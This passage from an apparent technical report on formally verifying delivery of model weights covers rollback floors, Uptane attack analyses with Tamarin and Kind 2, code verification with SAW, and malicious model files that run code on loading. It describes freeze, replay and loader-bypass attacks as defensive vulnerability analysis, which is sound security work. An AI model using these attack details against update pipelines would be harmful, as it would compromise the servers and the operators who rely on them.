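| Hardware counter | The counter of the machine it runs on | The hardware | Each machine has its own floor |
| Replicated store | The floor for the whole fleet | That attackers or faults do not hit too many replicas at once | The store needs its own proof |
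| Digest from the control plane | The exact release to load | The control plane and its backups | Every update needs a configuration change |

A hardware counter that can only go up can store the floor directly. Such counters can be slow. *Trust Management as a Service* (Gregor, Ozga and colleagues, 2020) reports a software service that handles counter updates at a rate five orders of magnitude higher than the counters of Intel's SGX platform. Speed hardly matters for a floor that rises once per release. The bigger problem is that a container can start on a machine whose counter nobody has raised.

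*Rollbaccine* runs the application on a primary machine, which sends its disk writes to one or more backups, all inside trusted execution environments. The primary waits for the backups only when a write carries a persistence flag. The hashes that protect the disk stay in memory, so restoring an older version of the disk cannot change them. After a crash, the recovering machine gets the hashes from the most up-to-date surviving machine and replaces any block that does not match. The recovering machine also gets a new identity, so that an attacker who faked the crash cannot keep the old machine in service alongside the new one.

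Its main theorem, proved by induction on the number of crashes, is that the disk always returns to a state that an ordinary crash could have left. Between crashes, the primary behaves like an ordinary disk, and each backup holds a state that a crash of the primary could have left. Recovery copies the state of the last active primary or one of its backups. The report contains a proof sketch but no machine-checked proof. The system also passed all 577 of its generated crash tests.

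The theorem allows for f failures, and the system uses f + 1 machines by default. If an attacker compromises all of them at once, the system detects the rollback but cannot recover. The system also protects only data that the application has flushed to disk, so a client that raises the minimum version it accepts without a flush can still lose that change in a crash.

*Rollbaccine* raised latency or cut throughput by at most 19% in tests with a database, a distributed file system and a simulated web server. With a simulated mail server, which flushes its writes very often, throughput fell by 71% and latency rose 2.7-fold. After a simulated attack on a 600 GB disk, transferring the hashes took 11 seconds and checking the disk took about 395 seconds, not counting the time to restart the machine.

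These overheads matter little for a floor, which is one small number. The weights don't need to be replicated this way, because their digests already protect them and the client can download them again. A small replicated store for the floor would be enough, but it needs a careful proof. *TEE is not a Healer* (2025) reports a safety bug in an earlier published algorithm for replicated storage where some replicas lose their contents when they crash. *Stephen* (2026), however, reports a verified replicated system that performs about as well as its unverified counterpart and resumes serving requests about 5 seconds after a crash.

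A digest from the control plane identifies exactly which release each new container should load, so the container needs no stored state of its own. The control plane has to store the digest instead, and restoring its database from an old backup could bring back an old digest. The service by Gregor and colleagues similarly stores an expected hash of each application's files and detects a rollback when the files do not match. A threshold of policy board members must approve changes to the policy, much like releases in the small client. For most fleets of short-lived containers, a digest from the control plane seems the best choice, with similar approval rules for changing it.

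### Withdrawing a release from many servers

Every withdrawal was immediately visible to the small client. In a fleet, each server s has only known(s), its latest copy of the approvals. It can check that |known(s)(r)| ≥ 2, but Install requires |sigs(r)| ≥ 2. After signer b withdraws from release 8, a server may still have the old list, so its check can pass when Install's guard is false, and guard strengthening fails.

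No protocol can make withdrawal take effect immediately on every server and also let disconnected servers keep working. Suppose the network splits and server s receives no messages. Either nobody has withdrawn release 8, or b withdrew it just after the split. Server s has the same information in both cases, so it must act the same way. If it keeps serving, it runs a withdrawn release in the second case. If it stops, it causes a needless outage in the first.

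A coordinator could wait for every server to confirm the withdrawal, as in two-phase commit, a protocol that makes several machines all accept or all abandon a change. Wang, An and colleagues (2016), in *Verifying Distributed Controllers with Local Invariants*, searched a model of two-phase commit with lost and duplicated messages and found no run in which one machine accepted a change that another had abandoned. They searched only small instances and checked only safety, not whether the protocol eventually finishes. The coordinator in two-phase commit cannot commit until every participant has replied, so one unreachable server would hold up the confirmation indefinitely.

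Expiring permissions put a limit on the delay. A coordinator gives each server permission to run a release for a period L, and the server stops when its own clock reaches the expiry time. Suppose the coordinator learns of a withdrawal at time T and issues no more permissions for that release. If no server's clock is more than ε behind, then every server has stopped by

> T + L + ε

With L = 10 minutes and ε = 5 seconds, even a server that never receives notice of the withdrawal stops within 10 minutes and 5 seconds. The modeller can add this to the small model by weakening Install's guard to "at least two keys approved r at some moment in the last L + ε" and adding an event that stops the server in time. Gregor and colleagues similarly limit how long their service's certificates last so that operators install new versions promptly.

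The drawback is that a long network failure also stops servers running good releases. If servers renew a ten-minute permission every five minutes, they can keep running through any interruption shorter than five minutes. A thousand servers would send only three or four renewal requests per second, so the choice of the permission length L depends mostly on how long an outage the operator can tolerate and how dangerous a withdrawn release might be.

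### Refinement and confidentiality

Refinement preserves safety because every run of the detailed client matches a run that the small model allows. It may not preserve confidentiality, which depends on comparing runs. For an observer to learn nothing about a secret key, every run with one key must have a matching run with another key that looks the same from outside. A refinement may remove some of these matching runs, and the observer could then learn something about the key.

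The detailed client, for example, can fetch a release's files in any order. Suppose a malicious programmer makes the order depend on a 256-bit secret key stored on the server. There are more than 2²⁵⁶ ways to order 58 files, so whoever runs the hub could work out the whole key from one download. Every Fetch still meets its obligation, and the client still installs only approved weights. Jaeger and Hardin give a simpler example, in which an operation may return either true or false, and a valid refinement returns the bits of a private key, one per call.

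*Putting Strong Linearizability in Context* (2019) shows the same problem in a stack shared by several parts of a program, where a correct refinement leaks a secret that the original protected. *On Strong Observational Refinement and Forward Simulation* adds that forward simulation preserves such properties when they already hold against an adversary who controls the order of events. That probably doesn't help in the download example, because an adversary who knew the key could already choose a revealing order in the abstract model.

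Fixing the order of the files in the model would remove this particular leak. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2025) offer a more general solution in *Generalized Security-Preserving Refinement for Concurrent Systems*, which adds a condition to refinement. Each detailed step must either leave what other parties can observe unchanged or match an abstract step with the same status under the security policy. In one example, a program increases a shared counter, finds that the policy forbids its message, and restores the counter. The final state is correct, but another program may have seen the change. Ordinary refinement can miss this leak, while their condition rules it out. They checked their proofs with the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL.

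Their model leaves out timing, and rollback can make timing leaks worse. Kirschte and colleagues describe an earlier rollback defence that limited how often a program could release a result, but not how often it could compute one. An attacker could restore the old state, repeat the computation and learn a little more from each running time. The design by Kirschte and colleagues therefore limits how often the program can compute a result. A client that loads an old release before checking the floor would have a similar weakness if the loading time depended on a secret.

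## Checking the update protocol against network attackers and stolen keys

The small client installs a release when |sigs(r)| ≥ 2, so its proof starts from the fact that at least two keys signed the release. A real client has to infer this by checking the signatures on messages it receives over a network. The invariant proof assumes this inference is correct.

The inference can be wrong even if nobody forges a signature. Suppose signers a and b also approve releases for internal testing, using the same keys and message format. Both sign release 12 for the test cluster. An attacker copies the two messages and sends them to a production server, which finds two valid signatures and installs release 12. The small model treats this as a legitimate run because Sign(a, 12) does not record what the approval was for. Adding the word "production" to the signed message would fix the problem once someone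 noticed it.

### What the symbolic attacker can do

Most protocol analyses use a model of the attacker that Danny Dolev and Andrew Yao published in 1983. The attacker controls the network, so he can read, drop, delay, replay and alter any message, and send messages of his own. He cannot break cryptography without the keys. Messages are symbolic expressions, not strings of bits, and fixed rules determine what he can make from the messages he has:

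```
from x and y                  the pair ⟨x, y⟩, and each part back from the pair
from x                        H(x), but never x from H(x)
from x and the secret key k   sign(x, k)
from sign(x, k)               x, but never k
```

To model a stolen key, the analyst gives the key to the attacker. In the symbolic model, the attacker can never find two files with the same digest, so a symbolic proof does not cover weak hash functions. Tools such as CryptoVerif and EasyCrypt use bit strings and probabilities instead, but they usually require much more manual work.

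Tamarin and ProVerif are protocol verifiers that assume the symbolic attacker. The user describes how each party sends and accepts messages and states a property. The tool then tries to prove that the property holds for any number of protocol runs, or to find an attack. No algorithm can do this for every protocol, so either tool may run forever. Rollback protection is particularly awkward to verify because the property compares version numbers across several updates.

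Kind 2 is a general-purpose model checker that supports integers of any size, so it handles version numbers more easily. However, it has no built-in model of cryptography, so when used alone it reports attacks in which somebody forges a signature without the key.

### Tamarin first, then Kind 2

Uptane adapts The Update Framework's signing roles to cars. Lorch, Larraz and colleagues (2024) combined Tamarin and Kind 2 to check it in *A Comprehensive, Automated Security Analysis of the Uptane Automotive Over-the-Air Update Framework*.

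A car contains many small computers called control units. A primary unit downloads updates, along with signed metadata from two repositories, and passes the updates to the secondary units. The director repository chooses the software for each car and signs each new list of instructions automatically, so its keys are online. The image repository stores the software and signs its own list of files with keys that should stay offline. The primary unit compares the two lists. A secondary unit with little computing power may do only "partial verification", which checks just the director's list. The study concentrates on these units.

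For each of ten kinds of message, Tamarin tried to prove two lemmas. Writing @i for "at step i", and counting a message as received only once the recipient has accepted it, they are

> No forgery: Receive(m)@i ⇒ ∃ j < i: Send(m)@j
>
> No replay: the same, and no other step receives m

The results determined which attacker Kind 2 had to deal with on each connection.

| What Tamarin found | Attacker in the Kind 2 model |
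|---|---|
| Forgery and replay are both possible | Can send any message |
| Only replay is possible | Can repeat any earlier message, but not invent one |
| Neither is possible | None on this connection |

The replay attacker stores every message sent. If f(j) is the message sent at step j, the attacker can deliver any of f(0), …, f(i) at step i. The messages contain actual version numbers, so Kind 2 can check that a unit never accepts a lower one.

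Earlier work ran the model checker first, then checked by hand whether the cryptography allowed each reported attack. Running Tamarin first avoids repeating that manual check for each property. Lorch and colleagues tried Tamarin on the whole protocol, but it failed to finish even with a heuristic they wrote to guide it.

The Kind 2 proofs depend on the Tamarin results. In some cases, Lorch and colleagues let each Tamarin rule apply only once or twice per run so that the search would finish. Attacks found under this limit are still valid, but if a "no forgery" result came from such a limited search, a longer run might contain a forgery that the Kind 2 model leaves out.

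### How 1,152 cases became 72

The study considers eight properties of the update protocol. Four require protection against freeze attacks, rollback attacks, mixed files and software written by the attacker. Two concern the report each car sends the director about its installed software. The director should accept only the latest report, and never one that an attacker wrote. The last two require that the installed programs work with each other and that each works with its unit's hardware.

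The nine threat models range from no attacker, through control of the connections outside and inside the car, to the theft of more and more keys. One gives the attacker control of the supply chain.

Uptane also has optional features, of which the study considers four:

- Repositories raise the version number whenever they change a metadata file.
- The list of files includes a version number for each piece of software.
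- The director checks the signatures on the cars' reports.
- The director takes dependencies into account when it chooses software.

Each of the four features can be on or off, which gives 9 × 8 × 2⁴ = 1,152 cases. Lorch and colleagues reduced these to 9 × 8 = 72 by making the four on/off choices variables in the model. When Kind 2 finds an attack, a function called blame assignment looks for a smallest set of features that must be off for the attack to work. An empty set means the attack works against the full protocol.

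Lorch and colleagues also shortened the runs by combining steps. In the original model, the primary unit needs nine steps to check eight metadata files and compare the two lists, while in the compressed model it needs one. They prove in their technical report that, for these properties, compression neither hides attacks nor creates false ones. The theorem applies only to their Uptane model, so anyone who compresses a model of weight delivery needs a new proof.

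Of the 72 cases, 69 finished. On an Apple M2 computer with 16 GB of memory, proofs took an average of 7 minutes 49 seconds, and finding attacks took 2 minutes 33 seconds. The paper claims proofs for 14 combinations of a property and a threat model, with six time-outs. Its results table has 17 proofs and three time-outs, excluding the cases with no attacker and with a compromised supply chain. The table is probably right, since only three of the 72 cases did not finish.

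### Rollback and freeze results

With all four optional features switched on, the results for the properties closest to weight delivery are as follows.

| What the attacker controls | Freeze | Rollback | Attacker's own software | Mixed files |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Proved safe | Proved safe | Proved safe | Proved safe |
| Connections outside the car | Attack | Proved safe | Proved safe | Proved safe |
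| The same, plus the primary unit's signing key | Attack | Proved safe | Proved safe | Proved safe |
| Connections outside and inside the car | Attack | No result | Proved safe | Proved safe |
| The same, plus the director's keys | Attack | Attack | Attack | Attack |
| The same, plus image repository keys | Attack | Attack | Attack | Attack |

An attacker can carry out a freeze attack without stealing any keys. Rollback protection holds against an attacker outside the car, but Kind 2 timed out when he could also tamper with messages inside it. If he also steals the director's keys, he can break every property in the table. The image repository's offline keys don't prevent this, because a unit doing partial verification never checks signatures made with them. An attacker inside the car can bypass the primary unit and send his own list and software to the secondary unit.

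Lorch and colleagues count six new vulnerabilities and five known ones. Going by their list of attacks, the six seem to be three new attacks and three old ones (freeze, rollback and installing the attacker's own software) that need a weaker attacker than people thought. For example, earlier work on Uptane assumed that a freeze required stolen keys from both repositories. Earlier documents had described four of the five known attacks without analyzing what the attacker needed.

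### Freezing a client by stopping its clock

To check whether metadata has expired, a control unit has to know the time. Control units often have no accurate clock, so Uptane lets them get signed time messages from a server. The freeze attack works like this:

1. The attacker blocks the time messages.
2. The unit's clock stays at the last time it received.
3. The attacker keeps sending the same old metadata.
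4. The version number has not gone down and the metadata has not expired by the stopped clock, so the unit accepts it.

The attacker doesn't have to forge anything, because Uptane's standard instructs units to abort if metadata fails verification but not if the time is missing. One passage in its deployment advice tells the primary unit to continue without updating its clock, while another tells all units to abort.

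The same mistake could easily go unnoticed in a proof about weights. The earlier formula for detecting a freeze compares the client's clock, `now`, with the metadata's expiry time, e. During this attack the formula stays true because `now` has stopped. The modeller needs a separate variable for real time and an assumption that the client's clock is never more than some δ behind it. A client can then report "up to date" only before real time e + δ. The assumption is reasonable for most model servers because their clocks keep running without the network, but someone still has to check what happens when a virtual machine pauses or loses its time source.

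### Replaying a report that never arrived

Each car's report includes a nonce, a value that should appear only once. The director rejects any nonce it has already received, which stops an attacker from delivering the same report twice. But if the attacker intercepts a report before it reaches the director, he can deliver it weeks later. The director will accept the report because its nonce is new, and will choose updates based on software the car no longer runs.

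Lorch and colleagues ruled out this attack by securing the connection to the director in the model, then ran the search again. Kind 2 found a variant inside the car. The attacker holds back one secondary unit's report and delivers it during a later update, and the primary unit signs it together with the other units' current reports.

An old message could cause a similar failure in a fleet of model servers that share a floor. The operator may raise the floor only to a release number that every server has reached. Suppose a server on release 9 reports its number, an attacker intercepts the report, and the operator then deliberately returns the server to release 7. If the attacker now delivers the old report, the operator may raise the floor to 9 while the server runs release 7, which violates the rollback invariant. The operator cannot tell from a nonce chosen by the server when the report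 was written. To check that a report is recent, the operator can send each server a new random value and require a signed report that includes it.

### Two harmless omissions that allow a rollback

Omitting both of the first two optional features exposes a unit to rollback, although each seems dispensable when the other is present. If a repository changes a metadata file without raising its version number, and the software has no version numbers of its own, the unit has no change in version number to check. An attacker can then replay an older list with the same metadata version, block the time messages so that the list doesn't expire, and supply the older software it names.

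According to the paper's text, an attacker who controls only the connections outside the car can carry out this attack, but the summary table also lists an attacker inside the car. Neither version requires stolen keys. For weights, the equivalent mistake would be to re-sign a changed list of releases under the old metadata version while the client compares only metadata versions. Blame assignment is useful here because reviewing one option at a time would miss the combination.

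### The response from Uptane's standards body

The standards body accepted the findings as legitimate. By the time the paper appeared, version 2.1 of Uptane addressed both attacks on the cars' reports, and a GitHub issue was open for the freeze attack. Lorch and colleagues were working with the standards body on further changes.

They did not test the attacks on a real implementation because they found no complete one that was freely available. Their model has one primary and two secondary units and leaves out the delegation of signing work, so a pipeline that uses The Update Framework with delegated signers would need its own analysis even if everything else matched.

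### Boureanu's earlier analysis

Ioana Boureanu analysed Uptane 2.0 in 2023 using Tamarin. Lorch and colleagues report that her analysis needed servers with 400 GB of memory, that some proofs took more than 20 hours and that others never finished. She considered five threat models and seven properties, including privacy and agreement between the parties, which the 2024 study leaves out. *Towards a Formal Verification of Secure Vehicle Software Updates* (Hagen, Lundqvist and colleagues, 2025) reports that she found several flaws and disclosed them to the Uptane Alliance.

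The two studies proved different things, so their running times cannot be used to compare the methods directly. Still, the times suggest that modelling the whole weight delivery protocol in Tamarin is a poor choice when the properties depend on version numbers.

The attackers also differ in what they can compromise. Boureanu lets them take over whole components, while Lorch and colleagues let them steal keys. Lorch and colleagues argue that stealing all of a component's keys is equivalent to taking it over, and give the theft of the primary unit's key as an example. That example seems wrong, because a hacked primary unit could also tamper with messages to the secondary units, and the attacker in their model has no access to connections inside the car. Similarly, in a weight pipeline, stealing a download cache's key is less serious than controlling the cache, because an attacker who controls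 it can also send each server different files.

### UniSUF: secure connections assumed

Hagen and colleagues at Chalmers University of Technology and Volvo Cars used ProVerif to analyse UniSUF, an update framework for vehicles. They set six requirements and divided the update process into 14 parts.

| Requirement | How they established it |
|---|---|
| The attacker learns no secret keys or software | ProVerif |
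| Files and keys come unaltered from the right source | ProVerif |
| Nobody reuses material from one update in another | ProVerif |
| No party processes the same material twice within an update | Proof by hand |
| Steps happen in the specified order | ProVerif |
| Every update terminates | Proof by hand |

ProVerif checked all 14 parts in about two seconds on a laptop, partly because the model makes strong assumptions. It assumes that the attacker cannot read, alter or replay anything on any connection except the last one, from the car's installation software to the control unit. It also assumes that no component is compromised, that all parties know the correct time, and that there is one software supplier, one repository and one control unit per car. The model allows any number of cars and updates at the same time.

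The two proofs by hand are short because their conclusions follow almost directly from the assumptions. All parties are assumed to keep a permanent log of messages and ignore repeats, so none processes the same material twice. They are also assumed to stop when an update's deadline passes, so every update terminates. But an update that expires without installing anything counts as terminated, so this property is much weaker than a guarantee that cars eventually get new software.

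Hagen and colleagues derive rollback protection from the two requirements about reuse. If e(r, d, ℓ) means that a party performs step ℓ on material d during update r, then the rule between updates is

> e(r, d, ℓ) and e(r′, d, ℓ) ⇒ r = r′

This stops an attacker from replaying last year's update package, but none of the six requirements compares software versions. If the producer's database lists an old version as the current one, the producer will create a new, unique package that installs it, and the rule will still hold. For model weights, this kind of proof could supplement, but not replace, a proof that release numbers never fall below the floor.

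For each ordering property, Hagen and colleagues also used ProVerif to check that the final event can happen. This serves the same purpose as Merz's check for events that never happen. UniSUF's secrecy requirement may interest developers who keep their weights private, since the Uptane study does not cover confidentiality.

### UpKit: freshness without a clock

UpKit updates connected devices with little computing power. A device starts an update by sending a request token. The vendor has already signed the software, and the update server adds a second signature that ties its answer to the request. A device that creates a new token for each request can reject an old answer without relying on a clock. An attacker can still block the answer, but the device can detect that none arrived.

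In 2021, Ponsard and Darquennes, in *Towards Formal Security Verification of Over-the-Air Update Protocol*, modelled part of UpKit in Tamarin. For the stage in which the vendor sends software to the repository, their main lemma is roughly

> Accept(V, m)@i ⇒ (∃ j < i: Send(V, m)@j) ∨ (∃ j < i: Reveal@j)

so if the repository accepts software m as coming from vendor V, then either V sent it earlier or somebody had already revealed the secret key of one of the parties. Tamarin proved this almost instantly, along with a check that a transfer is possible at all. Hagen and colleagues describe the work as covering integrity and the freshness of update requests, but not the full range of properties that an update system needs.

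A model server could use the same idea at startup by sending a random value to the service that holds the current floor and accepting only a signed answer that contains that value. For a new container with no stored metadata, this seems better than relying on expiry dates alone. However, the signing service would have to be online, and anyone who stole the service's key could sign an answer with an old floor.

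### What carries over to model weights

The attacks that involve missing time messages, delayed reports and unchanged version numbers are not specific to cars, and neither is the danger of letting one online key control what a machine runs. Partial verification exists because some control units lack the computing power for full verification. A server that can run a large model can also check a few extra signatures, so a weight pipeline has little reason to use partial verification.

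Some findings depend on the car's internal network, where messages between units have no built-in protection. If the connections within a computing cluster are encrypted and authenticated, the results for an attacker outside the car apply more closely. The results for an attacker inside the car are more relevant when the connections lack this protection or the attacker has broken into one of the machines. Checking that software suits a unit's hardware matters less for model weights, because loading the wrong format will usually just fail.

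The property that installed programs work together matters when one model is split across several servers. Suppose eight servers each hold part of the weights, and an attacker blocks release 9 on one of them. Seven servers now run parts of release 9 and one runs a part of release 8. Each server satisfies authorisation, integrity and rollback protection, but nobody approved the combination. The modeller needs to add the invariant that no server answers a request until all eight have loaded the same release.

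### Which update systems have formal analyses

Uptane has received the most attention. In addition to the two Tamarin studies, Kirk and colleagues generated attacks from a formal model in a 2023 project and tried them on Uptane's reference implementation, according to Hagen and colleagues. Freeze attacks worked when the implementation left out expiry checks. Researchers have used ProVerif to analyze vehicle updates since at least 2011.

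The evidence for The Update Framework's security is less clear. Ponsard and Darquennes wrote in 2021 that the available papers on it and on Uptane gave only informal security arguments. The surveys by Lorch and colleagues and by Hagen and colleagues mention no machine-checked proof of The Update Framework itself or of Sigstore, but both concentrate on vehicles and small devices and could have missed one. The Uptane results cannot simply be applied to The Update Framework, because several of the attacks arise from the director and partial verification, which Uptane adds.

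There appears to be no published machine-checked proof for a pipeline that delivers model weights. The part that the small client needs from a protocol verifier is fairly modest. Let Accept(r, M) mean that the client accepts release r with manifest M for production. The lemma is

> Accept(r, M)@i ⇒ ∃ k₁ ≠ k₂: source(k₁) ∧ source(k₂)

where source(k) means that, before step i, either the owner of k signed (r, M) for production or the attacker stole k. If at most one key has been stolen, at least one owner approved the release for production. Tamarin or ProVerif could try to prove this lemma, which would justify the signature guard in Install, while the invariant proof deals with release numbers and the floor.

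## Connecting the proof to the code that runs

The invariant proof and the signature lemma are both about formal models. The program that fetches release 9 is separate, often written by other people, and can have bugs even when both proofs are correct.

Keras, a popular library for building neural networks, had a fault of this kind until 2025. Its loading function has an option, `safe_mode=True`, that is meant to stop a model file from running its own code. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2025) reports that for files in an older format, the function accepted the option but never passed it to the routine that read the file, and didn't warn the user. If a modeller had made "safe mode is on" a guard of Load, the proof would have been valid, but the check it assumed would never have run for those files.

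To connect a model to a program, let α be a function that takes the program's state and returns the values of the model's variables. Every step of the program, from a state s to a state s′, should satisfy

> α(s′) = α(s) ∨ Next(α(s), α(s′))

This is refinement again, with the program as the detailed model. One can prove the refinement for all steps, generate the program from the model so that it holds by construction, or test it on recorded steps. The refinement fails if the program omits a guard, or if weights can reach the server by a route the model leaves out. The function α can also be wrong. For example, it gives the wrong state if it takes the loaded digest from a file on disk but the server has loaded a different copy.

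### Proving the code

The Software Analysis Workbench (SAW), made by Galois, is a tool for proving that code matches a specification. Galois says it can show that a program works on all inputs, or find a counterexample. SAW runs a function on symbols instead of specific bytes, unrolls the loops and turns the result into a logical formula. A solver then looks for an input on which the function and the specification disagree.

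In *Trusted Verification of Over-the-Air (OTA) Secure Software Updates on COTS Embedded Systems*, Mukherjee, Gerdes and Chantem (2021) applied SAW to a client for Uptane, the car update framework. Because an attacker who controls the car's ordinary software could alter the client, they ran the whole client inside ARM TrustZone, a trusted execution environment, on a Raspberry Pi. The client checks that a new image has a higher version number than the installed one, then compares hashes.

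The paper reports using SAW on memory handling, hashing and signature checks. The only proof it prints shows that the client's memory-copying function gives the same results as a reference version. This proof has no bearing on rollback, because a correct copying function copies an old release as accurately as a new one. The paper doesn't list the other properties proved or any bugs found. It gives stronger evidence that the client can run inside TrustZone than that its update logic is correct.

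A more useful target would be the few lines that decide whether to accept a release. Suppose a C programmer writes the floor check like this:

```
uint32_t r, floor;
if (r - floor >= 0) install(r);
```

The variables are unsigned, so the subtraction can never give a negative number and the condition is always true. With r = 5 and floor = 7, the result wraps round to 4,294,967,294, and the client installs release 5. The Event-B model uses ordinary integers, for which r − floor ≥ 0 is a correct check, so its proof can't reveal the bug. SAW should find it quickly, because the function has only two small inputs.

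Proving a whole client correct is much harder, because the client also has to deal with disks, networks and other programs. SAW analyses C code at an intermediate stage of compilation, so the proof would not cover a fault in the compiler's later stages.

### What a verified hash library covers

A team can reuse someone else's proof most easily for the client's cryptographic code. In *Verified Cryptographic Code for Everybody*, Boston, Breese and colleagues used SAW to verify the hash function SHA-384 and the encryption method AES-256-GCM in AWS LibCrypto, Amazon Web Services' cryptographic library. They proved that the code, a mixture of C and assembly, is memory safe and returns the outputs its specification requires.

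By May 2024, the verified code also included SHA-512 and ECDSA signatures on the P-384 curve, according to slides by AWS (2024). The proof for the two hash functions on x86 processors was about 1,000 lines long and took 150 seconds to run. The signature proof took just under 12 minutes, which is short enough to rerun it whenever somebody changes the code.

The slides do not list SHA-256, the hash function used in Kliukovkin's measurements. Unless AWS has since extended the proofs, a client that uses this library for SHA-256 runs code that the proofs don't cover. AWS says in its project description that it has verified only some algorithms, on some platforms, and in some cases only for certain input lengths.

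A proof that covers only small inputs doesn't extend to a model file of several gigabytes. In an older tutorial, Galois' *Part three*, SAW compares two descriptions of HMAC, a hash that uses a secret key, at ten input sizes from 0 to 1,000 bytes, because the tool could not prove a result for every size at once at the time. The choice of sizes is sensible, since several are just below or above a multiple of 64 bytes, the hash function's block size, where mistakes are most likely.

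These proofs show that the code computes SHA-384, but not that SHA-384 is a secure hash function, so we still have to assume that nobody can find two files with the same digest.

### Generating the code

Programmers can also write the verified version first and use a translator to produce the code that runs. *HACL* presents a library whose algorithms were written in a language designed for proofs and then translated into C. The C code was as fast as the fastest pure C code in OpenSSL and Libsodium, two widely used libraries, but 1.1 to 5.7 times slower than the best hand-written assembly.

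Python includes code from this library. According to the notes in CPython, the main Python interpreter, the proofs cover memory safety, correct results and "secret independence", which prevents certain leaks of secrets through timing. But for HMAC, Python uses the verified code only when OpenSSL's version is missing or disabled. A reviewer who finds verified code in a client's repository still has to check which implementation the client calls.

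For the small client, a generator could turn the event Install into a function whose first lines test the three guards. Somebody would still have to write the code that checks signatures and fills in `sigs`, and a mistake there would give a correct function the wrong input. The generator also has to choose a size for every integer, which makes overflow possible again. Code generation therefore works best for parts with clear inputs and outputs, such as a hash function or the decision to accept a release.

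### Comparing recorded runs with the model

Efremov and Shchepetkov checked what the code did without changing it. Their Event-B model describes the security policy that a kernel module enforces in the Astra Linux operating system. The policy is too abstract to compare with the kernel directly, so they wrote a second, more detailed specification of system calls, the requests that programs make to the kernel, and proved that it refines the Event-B model.

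One system call can correspond to many events. Creating a file and opening it for writing takes eight events, including permission checks on the folder and the new file. During tests, a monitoring tool records the kernel's initial state and then each system call with its result. A second program replays the calls on the specification and compares the results with those recorded.

| Specification | Kernel | What the replay does |
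|---|---|---|
| Grants | Grants | Continues |
| Denies | Denies | Continues |
| Denies | Grants | Reports a critical error and stops |
| Grants | Denies | Looks at the kernel's reason: ignores a lack of memory, treats invalid arguments as a likely gap in the specification, and reports a permission error as critical |

The tests ran more than 80% of the lines in the security module. Efremov and Shchepetkov translated only part of the specification into an executable program, by hand, and they report no defects found in the kernel. The system-call specification was also much larger than the policy, so the method may take more work than it first appears.

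The same comparison would work for a weight client. For each load, the log would record the release number, the digest, the keys that signed, the floor and the client's decision. If the log shows a floor of 8 and then a successful load of release 7, the replay stops at that load. A client that hashes one copy of a file and loads another will still log the right digest, so it is safer to have the model server log a digest of the files in its memory.

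High line coverage is little evidence that this kind of bug is absent, because the faulty subtraction runs in every test and gives the right answer whenever the offered release is at or above the floor. To expose the bug, the tests have to include a release below the floor.

| Method | What it covers | What one still has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Proving the code | All inputs to the proved functions, sometimes only up to a certain length | The specification, the proof tool, parts of the compiler and the surrounding code |
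| Generating the code | The generated parts | The translator, the compiler and the hand-written code that supplies the inputs |
| Comparing runs | The recorded runs only | The log, the function α and the choice of tests |

For most weight clients, it seems best to prove the small function that accepts or refuses a release, take the hashing from a verified library, and replay production logs to catch mistakes in everything else.

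### Loading the file is a separate step

After the verifier establishes which bytes arrived, their effect depends on the loader. In the detailed client, Load changes only the server's memory, the record of the running release and the list of approvers, which is an assumption about the loader. If a model file can run commands with the server's permissions, loading it could also lower the floor or switch off the next signature check, and the invariants would no longer be reliable.

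Digregorio and colleagues examined how five frameworks (TensorFlow, Keras, PyTorch, scikit-learn and XGBoost) and five model hubs handle this danger. They also studied the code of Keras's safe mode and of Skops, a library for saving scikit-learn models. Both are advertised as more secure ways to load a complete model, and they describe its structure in JSON, a text format for data. Many people consider this safer than pickle, the Python format that can contain code.

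They found six previously unknown flaws, three in each, and all six let a specially crafted file run the attacker's code during loading.

- A Keras file could name Python's function for starting other programs as if it were a layer of the neural network. Keras then restricted the names to trusted modules.
- A second attack got round that restriction by using Keras's own functions, first to switch off safe mode and then to load another model.
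- The third was the ignored option for the older file format.
- In two cases, Skops validated one part of a file's description but used another to choose what to run.
- Skops's tool for documenting models loaded any file that was not a valid ZIP archive with joblib, a less secure method, without telling the user.

The developers have since released fixes for all six, but Keras versions from 2023 still had more downloads than most newer ones, so many users probably still run vulnerable loaders.

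Hugging Face's scanners did not reliably distinguish malicious models from harmless ones. Several weeks after the flaws became public, Digregorio and colleagues uploaded their attack files to the site with its permission. It labelled two of the Skops files "Safe" because none of its scanners supported the format, and it labelled some harmless Keras models "Unsafe".

Users may trust these features too much. In a small sample of 53 survey respondents who had loaded or shared models, 44 worried that a file could run code when Keras's safe mode was off, but only eight worried when it was on. Google's security team told the researchers not to rely on safe mode to prevent this, because "models are code".

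A signed model can still contain malicious code. Suppose a developer downloads a base model with a malicious layer, trains it further, saves it and signs the result. The layer may survive the training and saving. If it does, every digest matches and enough keys have signed, but the server runs the attacker's code when it loads the file.

The safest approach is to use a format that can hold only numbers and a few simple types. PyTorch's `weights_only=True` option restricts a file in roughly this way, but the code that defines the model must then come from elsewhere and needs its own signature. The study did not test the security of the loaders for safetensors or GGUF, two common formats for language models.

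The operator can also deny the loader permission to change the floor, read secret keys or open network connections. A malicious file could still corrupt the model's answers, but it would be less able to damage the rest of the pipeline. The signed release should also name the approved loader version, since a file that is harmless in one version may be dangerous in another.

### Listing what a proof leaves out

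*Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026), a paper on AI agents, is a good example of how to state a proof's limits. An agent may read an approval, prepare an action and carry it out after someone has withdrawn the approval. The paper proposes commit-time authorisation, in which the service checks for a complete, current justification in the same step that makes the change. The detailed weight client follows a similar rule when it checks approvals at Load.

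He proved properties of this rule in Lean, a proof assistant, and lists three kinds of omission:

- The theorems have hypotheses. Examples are that every protected change passes through the check, that the services issuing approvals are honest, and that clocks differ by no more than a stated amount.
- The definitions contain simplifications. Whether a claim is authentic is just a yes-or-no value, and the check and the change form one indivisible step.
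- Some matters are outside the model, including crash recovery, changes of policy, and whether the Python services behave as the model does.

Readers can easily miss the simplifications because they don't appear as conditions in the theorem. Of the 139 theorems, 20 are counterexamples that show where a check or hypothesis matters. In one, a program bypasses the check and makes an unauthorised change.

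Santos-Grueiro also says that his two prototypes that split approval and action between services do not satisfy one theorem's hypothesis about honest issuers. The proof also assumes that a resource never returns to an earlier version number. Anyone adapting it to model weights would have to change this assumption if operators can deliberately return to an earlier release.

A similar list for the detailed weight client could begin like this:

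```
Hypotheses       Thieves hold at most one of the keys a, b and c.
                 No two files that anyone produces share a digest.

Simplifications  The client sees every withdrawn signature immediately.
                 A change to the pointer survives any later crash.
                 Load changes only running, memory and approvers.

Outside          The client's code, the compiler and the loader.
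                 The answers that the model gives.
```

Each hypothesis should come with an example of what happens without it, such as the earlier attack with two stolen keys.

### A checklist for the reviewer

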